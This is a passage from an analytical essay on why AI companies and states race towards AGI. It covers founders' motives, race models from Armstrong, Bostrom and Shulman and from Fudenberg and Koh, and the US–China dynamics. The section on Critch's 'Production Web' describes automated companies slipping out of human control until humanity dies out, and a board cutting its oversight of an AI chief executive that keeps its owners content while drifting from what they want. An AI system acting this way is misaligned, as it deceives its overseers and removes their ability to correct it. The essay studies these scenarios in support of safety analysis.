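It is harder to show that the leader was reckless, because that also depends on how high the risk would be without the leader's company, which the published estimates leave out. Suppose two founders would both tell a journalist that the risk is 15%. One thinks it would be 20% without the company, and is trying to make the world safer. The other thinks it would fall to 10% if the company closed, but carries on for the money or the glory, accepting five percentage points of extra risk for everyone.

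Anthropic describes its work as a "calculated bet" in a passage quoted by kouteiheika, a Hacker News commenter. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the field to others. Altman made nearly the same case against Google in 2015. Such a belief can be sincere and still mistaken, because founders easily overrate their own carefulness, and several rival companies cannot all be the most careful one.

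### The thesis of a shared ideology

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who formerly co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres try to explain why so many founders reasoned alike. They argue that the race to build AGI grew out of seven overlapping movements whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward to technology that will transform human beings or take them beyond their present limits. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists to do the most good they can, and longtermists to protect the very distant future.

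Gebru and Torres trace this tradition to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that its followers want AGI because they expect it to bring utopia, and that the pursuit produces systems with no defined purpose, which engineers cannot properly test for safety. On their account, people who fear extinction from AI and people who promise abundance from it belong to the same tradition, because both assume that superintelligence is coming and will be enormously important.

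The personal connections are real. Legg won a prize from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute, an organisation devoted to superintelligence, and DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through the institute's annual conference. The thesis also explains well why anyone attempted AGI around 2010, when many scientists considered the idea disreputable and there was little money in it.

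James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), compare the TESCREAL thesis to a conspiracy theory and point out that futurism also has a long left-wing tradition. Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), objects to grouping movements that disagree about so much. The charge of eugenics seems the weakest part of the thesis, because a movement's origins are poor evidence of what its current members want.

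A more serious difficulty is that people with the same beliefs have made opposite decisions. Many rationalists and effective altruists think superintelligence is coming and want governments to stop it, so the belief alone does not explain why someone founds an AI company. A fairly constant belief also does little to explain why people acted when they did, as historians found when they tried to explain the events of 1941 by Hitler's world view.

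Anthropic's recent history suggests that the ideology now matters less than it did. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. Anthropic has lost some of its old allies, but it is still in the race and has become a public company worth about $1 trillion. Developers may also have simpler motives. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, an essay against building AGI, accepts that some developers are altruistic but says that many want money, power or both.

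### Whether others would have founded the same companies

Altman implied that he was replaceable when he wrote that nobody could stop AI. If someone else would have built it at about the same time, the founders' intentions explain who is racing but not why there is a race.

Some of the evidence from OpenAI's early years supports him. Large companies were already bidding hard for AI researchers in February 2016, when OpenAI was two months old. That month Brockman sent Musk a list of what other companies were paying: Facebook had verbally offered one person about $1.25 million a year, and Apple, which Brockman called "a bit desperate", was offering $550,000 in cash. In 2017 Sutskever argued that faster hardware determined what AI researchers could achieve, and that given enough of it they would find the right algorithms. Hardware was improving for everybody, and that same year researchers at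 Google, not OpenAI, published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

Large companies could have spent heavily on AI for years, in advertising, translation or image search, without racing towards AGI. OpenAI's distinctive contribution was its bet that much larger language models would be much more capable. In 2019 several future founders of Anthropic worked out the "scaling laws" that made this prediction precise, and their team then led the training of GPT-3. Google had the money and staff to make the same bet first. It had also built capable chatbots before ChatGPT, but did not release them to the public.

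OpenAI's success did not look inevitable to the people involved. Musk wrote in December 2018 that without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google was "0%. Not 1%". Altman and his colleagues made such a change a few months later, when they created a for-profit arm and negotiated a multi-billion-dollar investment. Different leaders might have failed to raise the money or refused it.

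Anthropic delayed releasing Claude, but OpenAI went ahead with a product descended from GPT-3, which Anthropic's founders had helped build while they worked at OpenAI. The delay is therefore weaker evidence that individuals hardly matter than it first appears, because the founders' earlier work helped create the competitor that made their restraint useless.

Without these founders, somebody would probably still have built very capable AI, perhaps some years later. It is much less certain that several well-funded companies would have been openly racing to build AGI by 2023. Google might have kept a long lead and had less reason to hurry, but that would have concentrated power in a single company, which Musk and Altman said they feared.

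### How far to believe the founders

Most of what people know about the founders' motives comes from the founders, who usually had something to gain from their accounts. When Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 about "someone other than Google," he was telling a possible donor who was worried about Google what that donor wanted to hear. Musk offered to cover any shortfall in a $1 billion funding commitment, but OpenAI later said in Fortune that it had received less than $45 million from him.

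Many of the emails became public only because Musk sued, and each side chose documents that helped its case. OpenAI published messages in which Musk had supported raising far more money, while Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the founding mission and profiting from the decision. The trial did not settle which account was right. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the jury found Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits. The testimony cast doubt on both sides' credibility. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that five witnesses called Altman dishonest and that he admitted to having told "the occasional lie". Shivon Zilis, a former adviser to OpenAI and the mother of four of Musk's children, did not corroborate Musk's account of the founding.

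Accounts of how Anthropic began also differ. Amodei says he left OpenAI because he had lost trust in its leaders' sincerity, not because of technical disagreements, according to The Decoder. In June 2026 he put it more mildly, asking why anyone would argue with people whose vision they did not share and whom they did not trust (Business Today, 2026). But The Decoder also summarised a report that disputes over control, recognition and status had deepened the rift for years. These accounts could all be true, but Anthropic markets itself on safety and therefore benefits from the account in which its founders left on grounds of conscience.

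Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight. In their email of September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let the prospect of "financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and that this was why they had not challenged Musk over control. They had no obvious reason to invent that. They also asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" The question suggests that even two people who worked with him every day were unsure of his motives, so outsiders should be cautious about claiming to know them.

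Timing also helps in judging what AI leaders believed. Altman wrote his blog post about the threat to humanity before he had an AI company to promote, so it is better evidence of his beliefs than most of what he has said since. Hubinger's estimate appeared weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and in September critics suspected the company of using fear as marketing. But not all of Anthropic's incentives favored exaggeration. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", though companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. In October, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, thought in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the prospectus played the danger down so that Anthropic would sound like a normal company.

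Legg, Altman and Amodei have all described the danger over many years, to different audiences and in different commercial circumstances, so they probably believed in it. It is much harder to say whether they founded companies because of that belief or out of ambition.

### Starting the race and keeping it going

The evidence for the founders' influence is strongest for 2010 to 2021, when a few people could decide whether a new competitor would exist. This evidence does not show that their intentions keep the race going now. Musk, one of OpenAI's most powerful founders, left in 2018, and OpenAI then grew much faster than he had thought possible.

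Today's AI leaders often explain their conduct by their situation. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei called AI "such a glittering prize" that human civilisation finds it very difficult to restrain. In the statement that City AM reported, Marks named commercial pressure as one reason companies continue. Leaders have an interest in this kind of explanation because it spreads the blame, but it may still be correct.

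Anthropic is a useful case because its founders have unusual protection from shareholders. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the seven co-founders control holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters. An independent trust elects a majority of the board, and Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Investors therefore cannot easily force the founders to hurry.

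In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its competitors if it failed to do this. Hubinger worries most about this process. Anthropic's founders have enough control to drop the plan, but other companies could still continue with theirs.

Anthropic's leaders also created some of the pressure on the company when they chose to commit to large purchases of computing power. By Mowshowitz's count, it had about $131 billion in hand in October 2026 and commitments of roughly $800 billion, so it can pay only if its revenue keeps growing quickly. A more cautious successor would inherit those commitments.

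## How competition rewards cutting safety

AI companies often say that they would lose to their rivals if they slowed down. Whether they are right depends on how much speed they give up for safety and how close those rivals are. Allan Dafoe, who wrote the 2019 essay on structural risk with Zwetsloot, describes competitive pressure as a slope, meaning how much an actor's chance of winning rises if it puts more into winning while its rivals change nothing. In an AI race, much of that extra effort comes at the expense of safety, so competitive pressure there means how much an actor's chance of winning falls if it spends more on safety while its rivals do not.

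Cutting safety does not improve an actor's chance of winning if the winner depends on luck alone, or if the actor is so far ahead or behind that effort makes no difference. It helps much more when rivals are level. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two countries. Under its formula, if cutting safety raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 73% when the two are evenly matched, the same cut raises a 95% chance only to 98%, and a 5% chance to about 13%. On this view, three companies with similar models are under more pressure to cut safety than one company with a long lead, even if the same people run them.

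Dafoe expects rising pressure to drive some competitors out, while those who stay spend more on winning and less on everything else they value.

### A model of the race

The best-known model of how this pressure leads to disaster is older than OpenAI. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The race works as follows:

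1. Each team has a level of capability, which it cannot change.
2. Each team picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds the other team winning. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

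Now suppose there are only two teams and each knows both capabilities. Call the leader's safety level *s*, its lead in capability *L* and the enmity *e*. The follower can do one of two things:

- **Overtake.** It must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *L*. It then wins, and its AI is safe with a probability of about *s* − *L*, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *L*.
- **Stay behind.** The leader's AI is safe with probability *s*, and the follower values that outcome at 1 − *e*, so staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*).

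Overtaking is better when *s* − *L* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* greater than *L*/*e*. The leader therefore stays ahead only if its safety level is at most its lead divided by the enmity. It wants to be as safe as possible while still winning, so it chooses that level, or complete safety if its lead is larger than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and suggest that real teams might reach this level gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the other.

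With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Highest safety level the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | None |

In the middle row, the follower would have to drop to 0.2 to overtake a leader at 0.4, which would give it a 20% chance of a prize worth 1. If it stays behind, it has a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options have an expected value of 0.2, so the follower has no reason to cut safety further.

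The formula gives the safest outcome that can last, but less safe ones can last too. A follower that will lose anyway gains nothing by raising its safety level, and while that level stays low, the leader has to keep its own low too.

The follower never wins in this model, but the winner is dangerous because the follower is close. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence that being behind affects people in this way, since players in its laboratory race tended to take more risks when they trailed.

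### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average danger when chance decides the teams' capabilities. They compared three situations, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everybody's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1:

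| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | All know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five makes every case in the table worse. When capabilities are public, this is because the leader's average lead over the next team shrinks from a third to a sixth.

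More teams make the race more dangerous, with one exception. Extra teams can make it safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking. Only weak teams gamble in that situation, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many competitors.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows where it stands. A team that cuts safety gains a slightly better chance of winning, but also makes its AI more dangerous in all the cases where it would have won anyway. With one rival and no idea of its position, it would have won half the time, so the added danger is large. If it knows that a rival is right behind it, caution may lose it the race. AI companies now publish test scores for each new model, so they are closer to knowing each other's positions than to knowing nothing, although they can still hide what they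 have not released.

The model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and that each unit of safety reduces capability by exactly one unit. Neither assumption is likely to be true of real AI, so these percentages are not forecasts. The directions of the effects are more useful than their sizes, although even some of the directions change in later models.

### The attitude inside the structural model

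*Racing to the Precipice*, the standard structural model of the AI race, includes an intention, because enmity is an attitude. The model looks purely structural because nobody in it wants a disaster and every team responds sensibly to its rivals. But in the example with a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to zero only because the teams care less about losing, while their abilities and the rules stay the same. The leader's safety depends on the lead divided by the enmity, so the danger again can't be split into one share due to the lead and another due to enmity.

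Armstrong and colleagues gave all the teams the same level of enmity, but the derivation uses only the follower's. A leader with no ill will towards anyone would still cut its safety to the same level, because otherwise a team with even fewer precautions would win. Altman made this argument for competing with Google in 2015, and Anthropic makes it for its "calculated bet". In the model, the reasoning is correct for the leader, but a follower that reasons the same way forces the leader to cut safety, and neither company can be sure whether it is the leader or the follower.

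So the counterfactual test gives opposite results for the two teams. The danger would disappear if someone who bears no grudges ran the following team, but it would stay the same if such a person ran the leading team instead. The follower's intentions are therefore part of the structure that the leader faces.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a related problem, the "Saviour's Trap". It arises when competitors invest different amounts in safety research, so that one is more likely than another to build a safe system.

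However, a company can have high enmity without hating its rival. If its investors would lose everything if it came second, it has a strong reason to mind losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives a country that loses to a safe rival a payoff of 1 minus the "winner's advantage", where the earlier model has 1 minus enmity. The earlier model treats the number as an attitude and the other paper treats it as a fact about the prize, but we cannot tell from the mathematics which is right because the arithmetic is the same.

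OpenAI's founders fell out before any of them was earning much from AI, so at least some of the enmity in the present race predates the money. But a new chief executive who had no part in those quarrels would still face investors who expect to win.

### When safety helps to win

This argument assumes that safety slows a company down, which is only partly true. A model that ignores instructions or deletes a customer's files is hard to sell, so companies compete to fix such faults. Dafoe therefore sets aside safety that also improves performance and counts only the rest. Competition leads companies to neglect this remaining safety work. In AI, it probably includes precautions against rare disasters, since customers may never notice whether a company has taken them.

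One reader of Dafoe's work objected that competition often makes products safer, as with cars and baby equipment, because buyers will pay for safety. Where competition doesn't, buyers may not want more safety. When Ford sold seat belts as a $27 option, only 2% of its buyers took them. The reader thought AI was different mainly because its makers put outsiders at risk, and that AGI safety would not be a big problem if AGI could kill only its developers and their customers.

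Dafoe agreed that harm to outsiders makes a race much worse, but held that people can race into danger even when they bear all the risk themselves. Such a race resembles an auction in which every bidder pays, including the losers. Each higher bid can make sense for the person who makes it, but together the bidders waste money on a prize that only one of them can have. In a race, whatever raises one competitor's chance of winning lowers somebody else's, so all of them spend more on winning than they would choose as a group. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that every company ends up investing less in safety than it would like, while their relative positions hardly change.

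The reader and Dafoe agree on more than it seems, since both think that competitors adopt whatever wins. The danger therefore depends partly on what customers, insurers and governments reward. Those rewards are a structure too, and they could push companies towards safety if buyers could tell a careful developer from a careless one. That is difficult now because the disasters that matter most have not happened, so a careless company can have as clean a record as a careful one.

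### Outcomes that survive a change of actors

The AI researcher Andrew Critch extended the structural argument in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A "robust agent-agnostic process" leads to much the same outcome whichever people, companies or AI systems carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than that friend's.

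Critch's main example for AI is a story called the "Production Web". Companies adopt software that does managers' work, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mostly with one another, faster than banks, regulators or their own boards can follow. Their goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that the companies are doing harm. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

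Critch then retells the story with changes. In one version software replaces engineers before managers, and in another the banks automate and keep up. The ending is the same, because companies that automate faster keep displacing the others. Critch says the race to the bottom on AI safety is a process of this kind, since any company that keeps its standards falls behind. But Critch adds that such processes can also be good. Some industries have raced to the top, and hospitals or power stations can have routines that keep them safe whoever is on duty.

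According to Critch, a historian of the Production Web could truthfully write either that many actors each contributed to the disaster or that competition gradually took control away from people. Critch compares the two accounts to chemistry and biology, which both describe the human body. But the first account suggests giving each actor better aims as a remedy, while the second suggests reducing the pressure on all of them.

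The restaurant example depends more on intentions than Critch makes clear, because the group stays on course only as long as most of its members want dinner. We learn little about whether hunger matters by replacing one hungry person with another. Likewise, a race that would continue after any one chief executive left might still depend on nearly all chief executives wanting to win. Also, because the Production Web is a story, the similar endings of its versions show what Critch expects and are not independent evidence for it.

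Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems do what their operators want), raised a more basic objection by asking why these companies would stop serving their own shareholders. He argued that an aligned system could compete just as hard, give shareholders the profits, and warn the board about where things were heading. Since the shareholders in the story die, he concluded that their AI systems must have failed them, and that the obvious remedy is to build systems that serve them.

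Christiano also doubted that competition would wipe out actors who care about people, because caring costs so little. He estimated that someone who saves 95% of their income, when the average investor saves 99%, would lose about half their share of the world's wealth while the economy grew 10,000-fold. Simple compounding gives a smaller loss, about a third. A disadvantage this slight would take a very long time to remove anyone from the economy.

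Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition weakens it. A board might at first meet regularly with its AI chief executive to correct mistakes, then cancel most of the meetings because they slow the company down, while wishing that every other board would keep theirs. Christiano answered that a system which keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they want is a textbook case of misalignment. By this point they were partly arguing about what to call the failure, but they also disagreed about what to do. Christiano thought that aligning individual systems was the easiest way to reduce the danger, whereas Critch wanted more people to work on cooperation between companies and between states.

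Carl Shulman, a co-author of the 2013 model, sided with Christiano. He argued that a few powerful governments could regulate the companies and would have strong reason to prevent their own destruction, much as they have avoided nuclear war. If their AI advisers were honest, those governments would know about the danger. But Shulman accepted that competitive pressure is the main reason anyone would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. He also thought it possible, though unlikely, that the United States and China would knowingly take enormous risks even with good advice.

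Shulman's concession is the most useful result of the exchange for explaining the AI race. Christiano's objection is strong when applied to a world where companies have already solved alignment. In the present race, companies may deploy their systems before they solve it. Competition and technical failure are compatible explanations in this case, because a company in a hurry is more likely to release a system it does not understand.

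### When rivals can hold back

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level only once, but real companies can watch one another, slow down and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that care only about profit. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. As long as the more capable firm's AI is beyond what safety research can handle, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

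The result depends on how large that risk is:

- **Low risk:** the firms can only end up racing.
- **Middling risk:** they may race, or they may hold back together and let safety research catch up.
- **High risk:** only holding back is stable.

The model's low-risk case includes some alarming risks. Suppose that each firm's profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced, and by 10% a year if both kept pace with safety research. In the model, holding back is then worth more to the two firms only if racing carries at least about a 10% risk of disaster each year. Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction, spread evenly over its ten years, is a little over 1% a year. Firms that cared only about profit would accept that risk and keep racing, and with faster profit growth they would accept even more risk. The growth figures are invented, but the example shows why fear of disaster may not be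 enough to stop a race.

The firms accept so much risk because they lose only their own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also counted the losses to society. So what the people in charge care about can change the outcome even here, where the rivals and their rewards are identical.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy is harmful, which seems to contradict the 2013 result that information is harmful. A firm that can hide its progress for some time can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it is more tempted to break an understanding. The results differ because in a race with a single choice, knowing that a rival is close only encourages a team to cut safety, whereas firms that can respond to each other can use that knowledge to punish a cheat. Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to how AI companies behave, since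 these companies release new systems several times a year and adjust to one another's releases.

Newer research agrees with older research about the effect of the number of competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting the same resources among more companies shifts them from safety towards speed. It also calls the mechanism by which competition leads to underinvestment in safety "familiar". Economists now argue more about the size of this effect than about whether it exists.

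*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* suggests that countries might also hold back out of self-interest. Suppose two evenly matched countries can each stop or race at a safety level of 0.85, treated here as the chance that a racer's AI is safe. As before, racing against a country that has stopped raises the chance of winning from 50% to 73%. If the winner's advantage is above about 0.47, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Below about 0.2, each does better by stopping. In between, each does better by matching the other's choice.

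Both models have only two players, but a third company could cause a deal between two others to fail. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, neither firm can change the rate at which safety research advances, whereas real companies decide how many safety researchers to hire. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* has the same two limits and acknowledges both.

Even so, two quite different models have a middle range in which the same structure can produce either a race or restraint. Economists call this an assurance game, and its outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. The heads of the leading American companies may be in one. In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to slow down so safety research could catch up, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon said they agreed. But a leader who intended to race regardless would also gain by persuading the others to slow down,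 so none of them can safely rely on those statements alone.

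## How states' beliefs about a race help to create it

Two governments that would both rather hold back can still end up racing if each expects the other to race. Their intentions don't fully explain such a race, because neither wants it. Structure doesn't fully explain it either, because the same governments, with the same technology and no authority above them, would hold back if they trusted each other more.

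### How much trust restraint needs

Suppose two states must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. Each values the outcomes as follows:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game. If *p* is the probability that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better only if *p* is above two thirds.

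A state that sees a 50% chance of its rival racing expects a payoff of 2 from holding back and 2.5 from racing, so it races. If its rival makes the same estimate, both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had held back. Each then sees the other racing and concludes that it was right to be suspicious.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from holding back at any probability. A state would then race even if it were certain that the other would hold back, so more trust would not help. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the payoff for racing alone falls to 1 instead, a state would hold back once it was more than 40% confident that its rival would too. So two leaders could both see a 50% chance that the other will hold back, and only the one who cares more about supremacy would race.

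The value of racing alone depends on both a leader's wishes and the size of the prize, as enmity does in the model of competing AI teams. What leaders value therefore helps determine which game they are in, and trust matters only in some of those games.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence is an assurance game, or "trust dilemma". In their example, a state gets 10 if both states hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The threshold is so low because they consider a joint race far worse than joint restraint.

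A state's estimate of its own chances can also affect whether it races. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a state tempted to break an agreement on AI. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, and racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, cheating looks rational only if the state believes its odds of winning are at least about 3 to 1. If winning is worth twice as much, cheating becomes very tempting.

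### When fear of disaster restrains a state

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also allows a disaster to be worse than losing. Suppose that two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all race, again with a 15% risk of disaster if the winner has raced. Under the paper's formulas, each state should race whatever the other does if it considers a disaster less than 1.1 times as bad as winning is good. If both put the figure between 1.1 and about 3.9, they are in an assurance game. Above about 3.9, each should hold back even if its rival races.

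States with unequal chances of winning face different choices. In this model, a state with a 90% chance of winning would hold back even while its rival raced. The trailing state would race even if the leader had stopped, unless it thought a disaster would be almost three times as bad as winning would be good. If the United States is ahead, the model therefore implies that it can hold back more easily than China can, which is nearly the opposite of how American politicians usually talk about the race.

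*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the bleaker conclusion that the expected harm from a disaster has no effect on when a state deploys AGI. It contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that waits survives, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the paper's AGI race, waiting reduces neither the chance of a global catastrophe nor the harm it would do to the state, so fear of a catastrophe gives the state no reason to wait.

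The two models differ on whether restraint makes anyone safer, and leaders have to judge that for themselves. Altman assumed that restraint doesn't when he argued for founding OpenAI in 2015.

### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range nuclear missiles. The belief was false, but it helped drive a build-up.

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and then launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American intelligence predicted that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap,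 but some of his evidence came from secret spy flights that he did not want to reveal. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and won.

By September 1961, satellite photographs had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four.

The United States had meanwhile sped up its missile programmes and arranged to base medium-range missiles in Italy and Turkey. Kennedy expanded the programmes further, and the country eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union was now in fact behind. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up the difference, and by the end of the decade his successors had built more than a thousand intercontinental missiles. The false belief that the Soviet Union had a large arsenal had thus helped lead it to build one.

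The false belief explains only part of the buildup. Once fear of a rival has started a programme, people at home with a stake in it can keep it going after the fear has gone. Kennedy's government made some of its largest missile decisions after it knew that the gap did not exist. By then the Air Force was asking for far more than 1,000 Minutemen, and a president who had campaigned on American weakness could not easily cut back. If the satellites had flown three years earlier, the United States would probably still have built Minutemen, but it might well have built fewer.

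### What the United States says and funds

Chinese officials have good reasons to think that the United States is racing. Its 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in the title. In a March 2026 document quoted by the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the White House refers to a "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance" and asks Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced a plan for an "AI-first" fighting force.

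The government's spending gives a weaker impression of a race. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) noted that governments were putting relatively little money into frontier AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that companies published many of their models for anyone to download. They thought this unlikely in a real race between states. Private companies are investing far more. By the estimates Ferguson uses, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle will invest $4 trillion to $9 trillion over five years. The federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of $10 million, less than a leading AI company pays some of its senior researchers.

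That distinction may not reassure China much. When Anthropic built Mythos, a model that could find serious flaws in widely used software, Ferguson thought it would alarm the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, regardless of who had paid for it. In May 2026 Anthropic also urged the American government to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China. A company can say such things to win support in Washington, but Chinese officials can read them too.

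American policy on chips is mixed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government set on reaching superintelligence first would be unlikely to do that. But by the November summit, the United States had imposed new curbs on AI chips, which CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed among the threats to the détente.

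Some of President Trump's statements in autumn 2026 treated AI as a race to be won, while others supported cooperation with China. Rendall and colleagues quote him as proclaiming, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But in September he and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On 19 November, the day they met in Shenzhen, Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", and said of superintelligence, "It may be too super." His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

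These statements can be consistent, because a president can reject global rules and still accept a few limits agreed with one rival. But they are poor evidence for a Chinese planner who needs to be two-thirds sure of American restraint. Trump has talked about both winning and guardrails, so people can find support for whichever they already expect, a race or cooperation.

### What China appears to want

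The Chinese government seems more interested in applying AI than in reaching superintelligence first, as its planning agency's list of priorities in November suggested. Rendall and colleagues find no public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues think some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose. They compare this with past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain overstated a foreign danger, as the Air Force did during the missile gap.

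Chinese companies' beliefs are harder to judge. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by the LessWrong user jacquesthibs (2026), reports that the heads of Chinese AI companies talk openly about systems that improve themselves, and that one company, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The post suggests that these companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If so, a company may race to AGI without thinking that the result could escape control.

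The Chinese government has become more worried about AI. According to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), its latest AI safety framework warns that AI may accelerate its own development. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that after an "intelligence explosion" AI could form goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

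The *Qiushi* essay is good evidence that people near the top of the Party can now discuss extinction in public, but weaker evidence of a change in policy. As jacquesthibs notes, some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion, and it does not call for slowing down. A government that sincerely fears an intelligence explosion has more reason to want limits, but also more reason to worry that a rival will get there first.

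China's behaviour is also difficult to interpret because it cannot buy or make enough advanced chips. A country that wanted to race but lacked the chips might well concentrate on practical applications, and so might a country that did not want to race. The best reading is that China is not currently racing to superintelligence as a national project, though some of its companies may be pursuing it. We know much less about what China would do with as many chips as the United States has, and a secret programme would not appear in the public evidence.

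### The case for a national race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American race in 2024. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind arguments of this kind:

- AGI is possible soon.
- Whoever controls it could dominate everyone else.
- National security therefore depends on who gets it first.
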